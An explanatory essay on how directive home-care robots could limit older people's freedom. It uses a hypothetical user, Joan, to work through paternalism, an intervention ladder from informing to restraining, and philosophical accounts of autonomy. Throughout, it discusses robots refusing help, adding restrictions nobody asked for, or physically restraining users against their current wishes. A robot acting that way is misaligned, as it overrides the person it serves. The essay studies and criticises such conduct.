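# How directive robots can limit human freedom, and how to keep them under the user's control

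## Robots that direct people: the terms and the worry

A directive robot is a robot that tries to change what a person decides or does, by speech, by withholding help or by physical action. Much of the writing about such robots concerns the care of older people at home. *Granny and the robots* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) gives a simple example, in which an older person climbs on a chair to get something from a cupboard. A robot that can predict the danger could warn the person or gently hold them back.

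Sharkey and Sharkey reached this example by small steps. A robot that helps someone live safely at home for longer has to supervise her to some degree, and a simple extension lets it recognise a cooker left on or a bath about to overflow. It can then warn her, and with a little more programming it can turn the cooker off. The next step is holding her back, which they saw as a possible "slippery slope towards authoritarian robotics". They considered it more extreme for a system to lock the door when a resident tries to leave her room, or to follow her outside and guide her home, and they compared this to imprisonment without trial.

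They did not rule out a robot stepping in. If an older woman is about to walk into heavy traffic and a robot could stop her, stopping her seems right. But they worried about having to trust the robot's sensors and classifications to determine what counts as dangerous. Their extreme case was a robot that takes high-calorie food away from someone to keep her from becoming obese. Standing on a chair falls somewhere between these two cases. People often do it, mostly without harm, and an eighty-year-old woman who does it may fully understand the risk.

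The slippery slope is a prediction, and the paper gives no example of a home that went all the way down it, though it describes one that stopped partway. Orpwood and colleagues built a smart home for a man with dementia, after keeping detailed records of his behaviour and talking at length with his daughter and care workers. The system turned off the cooker if he left it on for some time, but he could override this. If he went near the front door at night, it played a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed, and if he went out anyway, it alerted the staff. His sleep and continence improved. The case is weak evidence because it involved one man and no robot, but the system escalated from prompting him to alerting staff without ever taking the choice away from him.

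Older people have voiced the worry too. In the HRI Value Compass, an online guide to values in human-robot interaction, *Agency* describes participants who feared "bossy" robots, disliked the idea of machines overriding human wishes, and insisted on the right to turn down a robot's suggestions about exercise. A few even imagined feeling confined in their own homes.

### One household

The chair example leaves out most of what a designer would need to know, so here is a fuller one. Joan is eighty-one and lives alone. She has been unsteady since a fall last winter and takes blood pressure tablets. Nobody has any reason to doubt her judgement. Her robot has wheels, cameras, a voice and one arm with a gripper. It fetches things, holds out a glass, reminds her about the tablets, and can roll into her path.

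Three other parties influence what the robot does. Joan's daughter, who lives an hour away, chose most of the reminders and can look in through the camera. Her doctor wants her to take the tablets and eat less salt, and would like to see the robot's records. The manufacturer wrote the software, occasionally changes it, and employs operators who can steer the robot remotely. Any of them might want the robot to keep Joan off the chair, even though she wants the jar.

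### The terms

"Directive" describes what a robot does on a given occasion, so the same robot can be directive one minute and not the next. The robot isn't directing Joan when it brings her water she asked for, but it is directing her when it arrives at noon with a glass she didn't ask for and tells her to drink. In the definition, "tries" is shorthand for what somebody set the robot up to bring about, so the word doesn't require the robot to have a mind.

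Human autonomy is a person's capacity and freedom to run their own life by values they accept as their own, though philosophers disagree about what makes a value someone's own. In *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, the philosopher Paul Formosa (2021) says autonomy requires skills such as reflecting on one's values and trusting oneself to carry out a plan, a sufficient range of meaningful options, and room to act, without excessive oversight, on values that don't come from manipulation or oppression. Joan could lose autonomy in any of these ways. For example, a robot that did everything for her might leave all her options open but weaken her confidence that she can manage.

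Robot autonomy is the degree to which a robot acts without moment-to-moment human input. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) observes that researchers rarely discuss autonomy as more than this single scale, and argues for a richer account. The single scale is enough to describe Joan's robot. A high position on it does not imply moral standing, so other people don't owe the robot's choices the respect they owe Joan's, or need its consent as they need hers for many things.

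A robot can gain autonomy without the person losing any, though using the same word for both can suggest otherwise. Formosa makes this argument, and two cases in Sharkey and Sharkey's paper support it.

The first case begins with a man in hospital who spent an hour and a half asking for a urine bottle. When his wife complained, a nurse told her not to worry, since the staff would have changed the sheets. Sharkey and Sharkey suggest a robot wheelchair that such a patient could summon and tell to take him to the toilet. The chair would need a good deal of autonomy to find its way to the bed and then to the bathroom, and it would give the patient more autonomy too. In the second case, a carer uses a remote-controlled robot to restrain an older woman or take objects away from her. This robot has hardly any autonomy, since the carer controls its movements, but the woman still loses some of hers.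 So making Joan's robot less autonomous would not by itself protect her, because much depends on whose decisions the robot carries out.

Paternalism, in brief, is interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for that person's own good. The longer definition comes from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. On Dworkin's account, one party acts paternalistically towards another when three things hold:

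- The act, or the failure to act, interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy.
- It happens without the other's consent.
- The only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other's welfare or otherwise promote their good.

If the robot holds Joan back from the chair to save her from a fall, all three conditions hold, but they may not if one fact changes. If she asked the robot last week to stop her climbing on things and hasn't changed her mind since, she has consented. If the robot turns off her overflowing bath to save the ceiling of the flat below, it isn't acting for her own good.

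Dworkin calls the first condition the trickiest. In his example, a wife hides her own sleeping pills so that her potentially suicidal husband can't take them, and it is unclear whether this limits his liberty. The same question arises when a robot won't bring Joan the salt, since she is still free to get it from her cupboard. The refusal is an annoyance if she can walk there, but if she can't leave her chair, she has to go without.

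The third condition is hard to apply for a different reason, because it requires someone to hold a belief. A robot that follows a rule about salt doesn't need to believe anything about Joan's welfare. The belief belongs to her doctor, her daughter, or a product team that has never met her. An assessor who suspects paternalism therefore has to find out who added the rule and why.

*Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users* (Liedo, 2024) quotes an earlier definition by Dworkin that refers to "the person being coerced". The encyclopedia's version doesn't require coercion, and its clear cases include lying and withholding information. It therefore fits robots better, because they currently direct people mostly by talking.

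A robot can be directive without being paternalistic. If Joan asked for the tablet reminder, the robot is still trying to change what she does, but with her consent. People can change their minds about direction they once wanted, though. In home trials at the University of New Hampshire, one participant was at first interested in a daily reminder to put on the right shoes for a walk, but later found it too intrusive. Jing Wang, a nursing researcher on the project, explained that the reminder was starting to affect his sense of independence because he already knew he could manage (Sanborn, 2025, *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing*). We can learn little from one man's reaction about how common this is, but it shows that even a mild reminder can come to feel intrusive.

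### What a body adds

A phone could tell Joan to get down from the chair, but her robot can also block her by parking in front of the chair or hold her by closing its gripper on her sleeve. It can fetch things for her or refuse to. Riek, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, argues in joint work with the Spanish National Research Council's Institute of Philosophy that robots influence people physically as well as socially and cognitively, and that they bring new forms of paternalism.

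Fetching matters more than the original example suggests. A robot with an arm may be able to get the jar down itself, so nobody has to choose between warning Joan and restraining her. But the more she relies on the robot to fetch, the more a refusal affects her. If it stops fetching, she has to reach the high shelf herself, perhaps after a year without practice, whereas losing an advice app would leave her no worse off than before she installed it.

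A robot can also influence people in subtler, social ways. Scheutz and Crowell argue in *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy* that people treat a robot differently from a computer or a car because it has a body and acts on its own. Formosa draws on research suggesting that people apply to machines the social rules they use with one another, such as politeness and reciprocity, and that they are more likely to see human qualities in a robot the more interactive and humanlike it is. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on informed consent and social robots, adds that a robot can seem like a social peer and a calculating computer at once. The paper argues that this mixture gives the robot an unusual air of authority, and that users may hand decisions over to it out of trust and convenience. How far people defer to robots is a question for experiments, but a designer can't assume that Joan will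 take "please get down" from the robot as she would from a phone.

A robot doesn't have to look like a person for some of this to happen. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a wheeled robot called Stretch 4. People in focus groups likened it to a coat hanger, but the New Hampshire couple who live with one call it Robbie.

### What robots do in 2026

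Robbie is similar to the robot in Joan's kitchen. Several times a day it rolls into the living room of Brenda and Brian Marquis and asks Brian, who has a brain injury and dementia, whether he wants to exercise, yes or no. It also prompts him to eat and drink, reminds him about his medicine, and prompts him to wash when he goes into the bathroom. The typical version sells for nearly $30,000 and has a gripper that can pick up a water bottle and hold it while a person drinks through a straw. Brian told O'Brien that the prompts had almost set him free, because he can't remember to wash without them. His case challenges the view that direction always reduces a person's freedom, though it is quite different from Joan's because she can remember.

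The New Hampshire project has put robots like this into the homes of a few families for about six months each. In one home, the robot's tasks include raising an alert when a man recovering from a hip fracture tries to get out of bed at night. ROB-IN, the Spanish project that Liedo examines, is meant for people more like Joan, older adults who are mentally competent and largely independent. Its planned tasks include fetching things, helping with food and drink, and passing health information to relatives and medical staff. In November 2026, the news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reported that a Shenzhen company had brought out humanoid care robots that help disabled older people with feeding, bathing, using the toilet, dressing and walking, and that care homes in several places in China were trying out similar products.

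General household robots are also arriving, but more slowly. 1X's humanoid NEO is meant to open doors, fetch items and turn off lights. The Robot Report notes that owners can book a company operator to guide it through chores it hasn't learned, which in effect puts the manufacturer's staff inside the home. Notebookcheck's *1X NEO* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for the first American deliveries. O'Brien judged in June that humanoids were still far from useful in most homes, and that one that tripped could injure a person with limited mobility.

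Lifting a whole person is even harder. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid called AIREC pick up a medical mannequin from a bed, carry it to a wheelchair and set it down, with no human help during the run. The mannequin weighed 15 kg and the robot can carry about 35 kg at most, so the robot could not yet lift most adults. The robot also replayed a movement worked out in simulation, without adjusting as it went.

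The team pushed the simulated patient's chest at random moments with forces of 300 to 500 newtons to imitate spasms and other unexpected movements, and the controller learned to hold the body more tightly. That is the right response to a spasm. But if Joan changed her mind and struggled to get down, she would push too, and a reward for keeping hold of the body and reaching the wheelchair doesn't distinguish her struggle from a spasm. A robot trained to carry people safely could therefore end up restraining someone who resists, even though nobody on the project set out to build one that does.

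### The decisions to make

Anyone who designs Joan's robot, or has to judge whether it belongs in her home, must make a series of decisions, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

1. How strong is each intervention? A warning from across the kitchen and a grip on her arm can't go through the same approval.
2. What do Joan's autonomy and freedom require? She may need only open options, or she may also need assurance that nobody could interfere at will.
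3. May the robot ever override her for her own good, and on what evidence about her state of mind?
4. Whose instructions does it follow when Joan, her daughter, her doctor and the manufacturer want different things?
5. When she and the robot are both moving the same thing, a spoon or a walking frame, how much of the movement is hers?
6. How much allowance should the design make for her readiness to do as a robot tells her?
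7. Which reminders and advice should it give, in what words, and how often?
8. How does she refuse, stop it, undo what it has done, or switch it off, including on a day when her hands are weak or the network is down?
9. What tests would show that all this works with real users, and which standards and laws apply?

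## Rating how strongly a robot intervenes

The usual worry about directive robots comes down to a short argument:

1. The more strongly a robot intervenes, the more it removes a person's options or makes them costly to use.
2. Manufacturers are giving robots stronger ways to intervene.
3. So people who live with robots will lose freedom.

Wilson (2022) raises a similar worry in *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots*. The more autonomy a robot has, the less the person working with it may have, and older people often have little already.

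The argument needs two more premises to reach its conclusion. The first is that somebody will use the stronger means to direct people, since a robot may have a strong arm that nobody ever uses against Joan's wishes. The second is that what robots add to people's lives won't make up for what they take away, since a robot may open up more options than it closes. There are doubts about all four premises, but we can't check the one about strength without a way to tell which of two interventions is stronger.

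### A ladder for robots

The best-known ranking of interventions comes from public health. *Public health ethical issues* (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2007) sets out an eight-rung "intervention ladder" for governments. On the lowest rung, the state does nothing or only monitors the situation. On the rungs above, in order, it informs people, enables a choice (for example, by building cycle lanes), changes a default, offers incentives, imposes disincentives, restricts choice and eliminates choice (for example, by isolating patients with an infectious disease). Higher rungs need stronger justification, but doing nothing must also be justified, because people may come to harm from it.

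A version for robots has seven rungs: inform, remind, advise, nudge, act by default, refuse help and restrain. It leaves out taxes and subsidies because Joan's robot can't use them. It adds reminding and advising because robots direct people mostly by talking, and telling Joan that the chair wobbles is milder than telling her to get down. Refusing help roughly corresponds to restricting choice, and restraining her roughly corresponds to eliminating it.

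A government can't ask every citizen to consent to every measure, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics accepts that fair democratic procedures can sometimes authorise a measure instead. Nobody elected the company that wrote Joan's software, so it lacks that authorisation. A rung that is acceptable for a health ministry may therefore be unacceptable for a robot, even when the health benefit is the same.

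Designers may also want finer divisions near the bottom of the scale. Wilson describes a software architecture called Assist, which has four levels of help: supportive words, words that hint without directing, direct instructions, and gestures. The software uses what the user says and where she looks to estimate how much help she needs, then picks a level to match.

Dawson (2016), in *Snakes and Ladders*, argues that no clear measure puts the Council's rungs in order. Monitoring people is different from doing nothing. A cycle lane ranks above a leaflet, yet it gives people a new option and takes none away. It is also hard to see why taxing tobacco should count as more intrusive than paying smokers to quit. More fundamentally, Dawson objects that a ladder encourages policymakers to stay as low as they can, as if liberty were the only thing at stake.

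These objections apply to robots too. Joan's robot is still doing something while its camera is on. The ladder has no rung for fetching the jar when she asks, because that isn't direction. A design team determined to stay on the lowest rung would have the robot warn her when she wanted the jar. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) partly addresses these problems for public health. It argues that the original ladder makes every intervention look like a loss of autonomy, and proposes a two-sided ladder on which interventions can also increase autonomy.

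The Council calls its ladder a way of comparing alternatives and "not a formulaic device". The robot version can't settle questions by itself either, but it is a quick way to separate interventions that probably need little justification from those that need a lot. A proper rating also has to record what makes an intervention strong in the particular case, starting with whether the person can refuse it.

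### Opt in, opt out, no way out

Borenstein and Arkin, in *Robotic Nudges*, distinguish three designs. With opt in, the robot acts only if the user has chosen to let it. With opt out, it acts until the user stops it. With no way out, the user can't stop it except by not having the robot. Formosa gives an example of each: a robot that offers advice about clothes only when someone asks for it, a robot that calls the emergency services after an apparent fall unless the user cancels within ten seconds, and a tracker that regularly sends the robot's location to the manufacturer regardless of the user's wishes.

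Any rung can come in any of these designs. Joan might opt in to restraint, or have no way out of a reminder.

Opting in leaves the decision to the user, but Wilson points out that people may be too shy to ask for help or unsure whether they should. However, Wilson also describes a team, including designers with visual impairments, that was developing a guide robot for blind people. They rejected having the robot approach anyone who seemed to need guidance, because they wanted to decide for themselves when to have help.

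An opt-out design relies on people's tendency to leave default settings alone. Borenstein and Arkin note that many employees fail to join a company retirement plan even when joining takes little effort and brings them free money. Similarly, a medicine reminder that is on from the start will reach people who would never have set one up. Their main objection to this approach comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who warns of "subordination to the technology", where users feel controlled by a device they should be using to control their surroundings.

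Borenstein and Arkin compare "no way out" to speed limiters in some cars and police access to a mobile phone's location. Both are justified by the good of society. That justification is at least relevant to their own subject, robots that encourage owners to treat other people better, for example by giving to charity. It gives little support to a robot that keeps Joan off a chair, because the person at risk is Joan herself.

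The right design depends on what happens if she doesn't respond. Ten seconds is a short time for someone lying on the floor without her hearing aid, but for a fall alarm this favours opt out, because if she can't answer, she may well need the ambulance. Ten seconds would be much harder to defend if the robot were going to take the chair away unless she objected.

The official setting can also overstate how much control the user has. Formosa warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. If Joan does whatever the robot suggests, a robot that advises her only when asked may control her day much as one she can't opt out of would.

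### Why a barrier differs from a rule

Suppose Joan's doctor tells her not to climb on chairs. Joan can break that rule, perhaps for a good reason such as a smoke alarm that won't stop beeping, and tell the doctor afterwards that it was silly. If the robot parks against the chair and she can't move it, she can't use the chair, however good her reason.

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls this kind of control technological management. In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, Brownsword (2019) explains that rules set out what people ought to do but leave them the practical option of disobeying, with penalties or compensation afterwards. Technological management works beforehand, by changing what people can do. Hotels use it when guests can't take the lift to their floor without a key card. It can leave a person's legal rights unchanged, so Joan would still have the right to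 stand on her own furniture.

A range of softer measures lies between a bare rule and a barrier. Brownsword places surveillance at the soft end because it supports a rule by making it more likely that someone will notice a breach. If the robot reports each climb to Joan's daughter, Joan can still climb, but her daughter will call her about it that evening. Brownsword also observes that private companies regulate people when they build such measures into their products. A software update could therefore impose something like a by-law on Joan in her own kitchen without any debate.

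A barrier isn't always worse than a rule, because it involves no scolding or punishment, and people put up barriers for themselves, such as a gate at the top of the stairs. An assessor needs to find out whether this user can get past the barrier, since Joan may be unable to move a robot that a visiting engineer can push aside with one hand.

### The chair, rung by rung

The table below applies all seven rungs to the example of Joan's chair. For each rung, it lists which options the robot removes, how hard it is for Joan to refuse, whether she can see what the robot is doing, whether she can reverse it, and who chose the setting. The entries are judgements about one imaginary kitchen.

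| Rung | What the robot does | Options removed | Cost of refusing | Visible to Joan? | Reversible? | Who chose the setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Says the chair wobbles | None | None | Yes | Nothing to undo | Manufacturer |
| Remind | Reminds her that it can reach the top shelf | None | Almost none | Yes | Nothing to undo | Joan |
| Advise | Asks her to get down | None | Low: some guilt, or an argument | Yes | Nothing to undo | Daughter |
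| Nudge | Moves her favourite jars to a low shelf overnight | None | Low: she moves them back | Perhaps not | Easily | Manufacturer |
| Act by default | Fetches the jar unless she says stop within ten seconds | None, if she answers in time | Moderate: she has to notice and speak up | Yes | Easily | Daughter |
| Refuse help | Won't hold the chair steady for her | Climbing with support | High: she climbs at greater risk | Yes, if it tells her | Once someone changes the setting | Manufacturer |
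| Restrain | Parks against the chair or grips her sleeve | Climbing | Very high: she has to struggle and may fall | Yes | She can climb later, but can't undo an injury | Daughter and manufacturer |

Refusing the robot gets harder more or less steadily from rung to rung, which gives the premise about strength some support. The other columns don't follow the same order. The robot removes an option outright only on the last two rungs. The nudge would top a ranking by how hard each intervention is to notice, whereas Joan could hardly miss a hand on her sleeve. (Whether such hidden influence is acceptable is a matter for the design of nudges.) If the robot refuses to help and Joan goes ahead anyway, the refusal makes a fall more likely.

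A low rung can also constrain Joan more than a high one. For example, after her fall she might ask the robot to block the chair whenever she starts to climb, and to roll away as soon as she says "move". This is restraint, the top rung, but she can end it with one word. Her daughter might set up a reminder about the blood pressure tablets, which is a lower rung. It repeats every five minutes until the camera detects Joan swallowing one, and the robot reports every missed dose to the doctor. Joan can't mute the reminder, and it may put her off having a friend to lunch.

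Advice can have a similar effect without nagging. Wilson notes that a robot that constantly spelled out every correct step of a task would leave the user few choices. Each instruction would look harmless in the table, but the number of them would be a burden. Raters therefore need to assess a week of interventions as well as single ones.

So the rung is a first guess, and the rest of the row can overturn it. It would be sensible for assessors to base how much justification they demand on the worst entry in the row. If they averaged the entries instead, a robot's complete openness about its grip on Joan could offset the fact that she can't escape it.

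### From warning to restraint

The premise that robots are gaining stronger means of intervening is largely true. Joan's robot has a gripper, and researchers have built a humanoid that lifts and carries a light mannequin. But the arm that could hold Joan's sleeve also fetches the jar, so a stronger arm isn't in itself a stronger intervention. The argument holds only if somebody decides to use the arm to direct her.

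Sharkey and Sharkey feared that this would happen gradually, with each step making the next one easier. Prescott (2013), in *Sunny uplands or slippery slopes?*, sets out how to test such predictions. A slippery slope argument can be sound, but whoever makes it has to show how each step causes the next and how likely each one is. It also helps to look for "defeaters", which would stop the slide. Prescott was answering the fear that robots would leave older people without human company, but the test applies equally well to fears about restraint.

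Prescott illustrates the point with a forest in which each falling tree has a 90% chance of knocking down one neighbour. The expected number of fallen trees is only 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, even though the whole forest may seem doomed. The worst case requires a long run of likely events, and at least one of them will almost certainly not happen.

This is less reassuring for Joan, because her slope has only six steps from informing to restraining. If each had a 90% chance of following from the one before, the chance of going all the way would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 50% a step, it would be under 2%. Nobody has measured the real probabilities, and the steps are unlikely to be independent, since a single lawsuit might push a company up several at once. Still, the calculation shows that an unlikely-sounding slope can't be dismissed just because it has several steps. To judge it, we need to know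 what would push designers towards stronger interventions.

Several pressures could lead companies to make their robots intervene more strongly. If Joan ignores the warning and breaks a hip, her daughter may ask why the robot only talked when it had an arm. A care company that buys the robots to reduce falls will count falls, but not the times a resident wanted a jar and couldn't get it. And once a robot has wheels and a gripper, moving it up a rung may take little more than new software. These pressures are plausible, but that isn't evidence that they have had this effect in any company.

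Some considerations also count against such forceful intervention. A robot that grips an unsteady 81-year-old woman could cause the fall it was meant to prevent, and the manufacturer might be liable for her injury. Prescott cites a similar point by Joanna Bryson, who expects robot companies to avoid the expensive liability of taking charge of people's children. Prescott also argues that older people are a growing share of the electorate, and that governments which ignore their welfare will lose votes.

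The best historical evidence comes from an interlock that US regulators wanted in cars, which would immobilise a car if its occupants weren't wearing seat belts. The Department of Transportation estimated that it would save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year. Brownsword recounts that Congress still rejected it in 1974, after a debate in which opponents complained of technology and "big brotherism". Historians of the episode say that Congress saw the private car as a private space.

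In this case the slide towards restraint stopped, even though officials had estimated very large benefits. Joan's kitchen is more private than a car, which suggests that people would resist there too. But drivers were numerous, angry and able to vote, and the measure had to pass through a legislature in public. A relative can change a robot's setting on a phone without any such debate, and a frail care home resident may find it hard to object. Restraint is therefore far from inevitable, but the checks on it will be weakest where people have least power to complain.

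Prescott recommends safeguards against any slippery slope for which there is a convincing case. An obvious safeguard for robots is to treat each move up the ladder as a new function. If an update lets a robot that used to warn Joan start blocking her, someone should rate the blocking from scratch, and Joan should be able to refuse it and still get the rest of the update.

### What robots can add to a person's autonomy

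The remaining premise is that robots won't make up for the options they take away. Formosa uses two examples to show why a robot and its user don't have to divide a fixed amount of autonomy between them.

Sally is an older woman who can't move around by herself. With a robot, she can ask for a cup of tea while she reads her novel. She leaves many small decisions to the robot, including how to cross the room without treading on the cat. Steering it by remote control would give her more control over the robot but less time to read, which is what she wants to do. Sam is a businessman whose robot picks out his shirt and tie and orders his taxi while he reads documents for a meeting. Formosa concludes that both gain autonomy by handing over choices that matter less to them.

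Sally's case is the stronger intervention, because she had asked for the tea. Sam's robot chose his clothes without being told to, but he was grateful. If he had cared about his tie, the same behaviour would have been a nuisance, or worse if he could not turn it off.

Kim and colleagues measure human and robot involvement separately, which also challenges the idea that control is a fixed quantity. Many models of human-robot interaction assume that the two shares of control add up to one, so that 90% human involvement leaves 10% for the robot. In Kim and colleagues' scheme, human involvement is high both when an operator steers a remote-controlled robot and when an operator runs a swarm of drones. Robot involvement is low for the remote-controlled robot, which does almost nothing by itself, but high for the drones, which also pursue their own goals.

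This shows that robot control and human control can increase together, but the user may not benefit, because the human who gains control may be one of the manufacturer's operators rather than Joan. The reply to the freedom argument therefore depends mainly on cases like Sally's.

In Formosa's full account, a robot can raise a person's autonomy by putting more valuable goals within her reach, by strengthening the skills and self-trust she needs to run her own life, and by helping her make choices that are more truly her own. It can lower her autonomy by doing the opposite of any of these. It can also make her depend on a company, so that a faulty update takes away things she had come to rely on, or treat her with disrespect, for example by using signs of depression to sell her an upgrade.

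The evidence for the gains in skill and self-trust is limited. Formosa cites a review of social robots for older adults that found few high-quality studies but some signs of less agitation, anxiety and loneliness. The claim that these improvements would lead to greater autonomy is a further inference.

One of Formosa's examples also complicates the premise about strength. A robot notices that its user is overcome with emotion and has just given a command with serious consequences, so it refuses to carry the command out for a while, to give her time to calm down and think. This refusal is one level below restraint, but Formosa counts it as a possible gain in autonomy because her eventual choice may be better considered. It is unclear whether a robot could judge someone's state of mind well enough to be trusted with this.

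### Where handing things over stops helping

Sally and Sam delegated small things. Formosa thinks that delegating more important decisions would reduce a person's autonomy, even if the person opted in and the robot chose well. For example, if a robot decided which phone calls Sam heard about, or which school his child went to, he would have less control over an important part of his life. Better results might justify the arrangement overall, but Sam would still have less autonomy.

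The other limit is that someone who lets a robot make most of her decisions may get worse at making them. Formosa takes this worry from the philosopher Shannon Vallor's work on "moral deskilling" and argues for it without measuring it, so how fast such skills fade and whether practice brings them back remain open questions. Experimenters have measured a different effect, in which people feel less in control of a movement they share with a robot. If Joan lost the habit of deciding things, no row of the table would record the loss, since she could have asked for every act of help.

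Wilson adds that too little help also limits people, because they may be unable to finish a task without it. A designer who rationed the robot's help to keep Joan in practice could leave her without her jar, and would be making a new kind of paternalistic decision.

Much therefore depends on which choices are important to the user, and the designer can't tell this from the choices alone. Choosing a tie is trivial to Sam but might be a great pleasure to someone else. Joan may be glad never to climb for a jar again as long as she decides what goes in the soup, or she may care little about the soup and be proud that she can still reach the top shelf. The designer has to ask her, and ask again after a few months, because her answer may change once she has lived with the robot.

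## Settling what autonomy and freedom require

Asking Joan what matters to her won't settle everything, because she may give different answers at different times. Suppose that on Sunday she tells the robot to lock the biscuits in a cupboard only it can open and not to give her any after supper, because she has been eating half a packet in bed and feeling sick in the morning. At eleven on Tuesday night she asks for the biscuits. Whether the robot follows Sunday's instruction or Tuesday's, it will be doing something she told it to do.

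The same conflict can arise with more at stake. *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* (Li, 2022) considers a robot that, for safety reasons, stops someone from leaving a building. If the person can't make safe decisions, handing this one to the robot may enhance their autonomy, but it may also undermine their freedom to decide. A designer who promises to "respect autonomy" therefore hasn't specified whether the robot should stop the person.

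### Which wish is Joan's own?

If autonomy means living by values a person accepts as their own, both of Joan's wishes might count as hers, so we need a more precise account of what makes a wish her own.

The oldest modern account is Kant's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains moral autonomy, usually traced to Kant, as the capacity to deliberate and give oneself the moral law instead of merely following other people's orders. A robot that followed Kant's account would have to let Joan reason for herself. It could tell her what the biscuits do to her stomach, but it shouldn't frighten her or pretend the packet is empty. Kant's account gives less guidance on whether the robot should open the cupboard, because eating a late biscuit isn't really a moral question. Formosa explains that later philosophers widened the idea of rational self-government to include living by one's own authentic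 desires.

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account is about those desires. Joan has a first-order desire for biscuits, and she may also have second-order desires, or desires about what to desire. If she wants a particular desire to move her to act, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* contrasts persons, who have such volitions, with "wantons", who don't care which of their desires wins. An unwilling addict takes the drug while wishing that the craving didn't move him. According to a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, his will isn't free because it isn't the will he wants to have.

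If Joan asks for biscuits on Tuesday while wishing she didn't want them, she resembles the unwilling addict, and keeping the cupboard shut helps the desire she wants to win. But if she has thought it over and decided that at eighty-one she would rather have the biscuits than a settled stomach, she endorses her desire for them, and the robot should open the cupboard. She might use the same words in both cases, so the robot can't tell from the request alone which it is.

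Frankfurt adds that someone can feel unfree even when her will matches her second-order volition, if she knows that the match is not her own doing but "only a happy chance". This is a reason to distinguish a lock Joan asked for from one the manufacturer added. Both keep her from the biscuits, but only the first is her own doing. Even that lock controls only what she eats, so she may still crave the biscuits.

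On John Christman's account, as Formosa summarises it, people act autonomously when they act on values that they wouldn't revise if they became aware of the influences behind them. Suppose Joan's daughter had set the robot to read out Joan's weight every morning, and after three weeks of this Joan asked for the lock. If Joan would withdraw the request on learning what her daughter had done, the request wasn't autonomous. To meet Christman's standard, the robot would have to keep a record of how it had influenced Joan's wishes and show it to her.

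Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts are procedural, meaning they test how someone arrived at a choice rather than what she chose. Critics object that choices shaped by an oppressive upbringing can pass such a test. The standard example, which Formosa repeats, is a 1950s housewife who sincerely accepts that a woman should be under her husband's control, because her upbringing has left her unable to see what is wrong with the idea. Substantive theories avoid this result by requiring people to act on the right values, such as the equal dignity of all rational agents. If Joan learned as a girl that decent women leave the biscuits for the men, and wants the lock because she thinks she doesn't deserve them, a substantive theorist could reject the instruction she gave on Sunday, however calmly she gave it.

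The problem is that somebody has to decide which values are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out that people in diverse societies disagree deeply about values, and that procedural accounts already set strict conditions for endorsement. The objection is stronger for robots, because one company's list of values would apply in every home that bought one. Formosa makes the milder suggestion that a robot could alert someone to past oppression that might be influencing her choice without her knowing it. Joan would still make the decision, though she may not welcome the topic.

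### Options and company

Joseph Raz imagined a man stuck in a dark pit who can choose only whether to eat, sleep or scratch his left ear, now or a little later. He might choose with perfect clarity, but he has too few options to be autonomous. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists Raz's three conditions for autonomy: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence.

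A designer who follows Raz has to consider Joan's whole life. If the robot locks only a cupboard, she still has toast, the radio and her friends. If it also controls the kettle, the chair and the front door, the restrictions together bring her closer to the pit, even though each may look trivial. Raz's condition of independence matters too, so a lock that Joan requested under pressure from her daughter is worse than one she asked for on her own initiative.

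It is less clear whether bad options count towards the range of options that autonomy requires. Raz thought that autonomy has value only in the pursuit of the good, and that losing bad options doesn't reduce that value. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that these claims are too strong, and Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that some people may need access to options that are immoral in some respects. Biscuits aren't immoral, so Raz's view gives no reason to exclude them. But a health company might be tempted to treat every unhealthy option as worthless, which would make Joan's life duller.

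Wall also argues that surroundings that support autonomy have a conservative side, which is in tension with readily embracing technological change. On this view, an update that removes a function Joan relies on could be a loss to her even if it adds two better ones.

"Relational autonomy", also the title of a 2000 collection edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, is the name for a family of views according to which people develop and keep their autonomy through their relationships. One reason is that running one's own life takes self-respect and self-trust, which other people can strengthen or weaken. If Joan and her daughter worked out the biscuit plan together, the lock may be part of how Joan manages her life with other people's help. If the robot announces in front of a neighbour that Joan isn't allowed any biscuits, the announcement may hurt her self-respect more than the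 lock does.

### A test in a palliative care hospital

Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) used the relational view to interpret a trial of Nyam, a feeding robot, in a Barcelona hospital for geriatric and palliative care. Nine patients aged 52 to 86 took part, all with severe difficulty moving their upper bodies and none with dementia. Each had a snack with the robot on five days. Three patients used a version controlled by a button, three used one that responded to their gaze and open mouth, and three used one that also talked and made facial expressions. A researcher observed each patient's fourth or fifth snack and interviewed the patient afterwards.

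The robot reliably brought yogurt to the patients' mouths, and its degree of autonomy made no noticeable difference to the meals. The patients had very little choice. They couldn't pick their snack because custard and rice pudding fell off the spoon, and one man who asked for custard got non-fat yogurt. The engineer usually needed about twenty minutes to calibrate the robot, but once or twice it took up to forty-five minutes. Sometimes more than seven people waited in a small shared room during calibration. Yet the patients spoke very positively about their autonomy and well-being.

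This is puzzling if autonomy means making one's own decisions without interference. Vallès-Peris and colleagues explain it by how the robot changed the patients' relationships. Grandchildren who didn't usually visit came to see it, relatives made video calls, and a hospital director dropped in on a man who usually spent the day alone. An 83-year-old patient was pleased that the hospital counted on him for such things. The researchers call this the robot's capacity for "heteronomy", meaning its ability to form connections with many people and things rather than a lack of autonomy.

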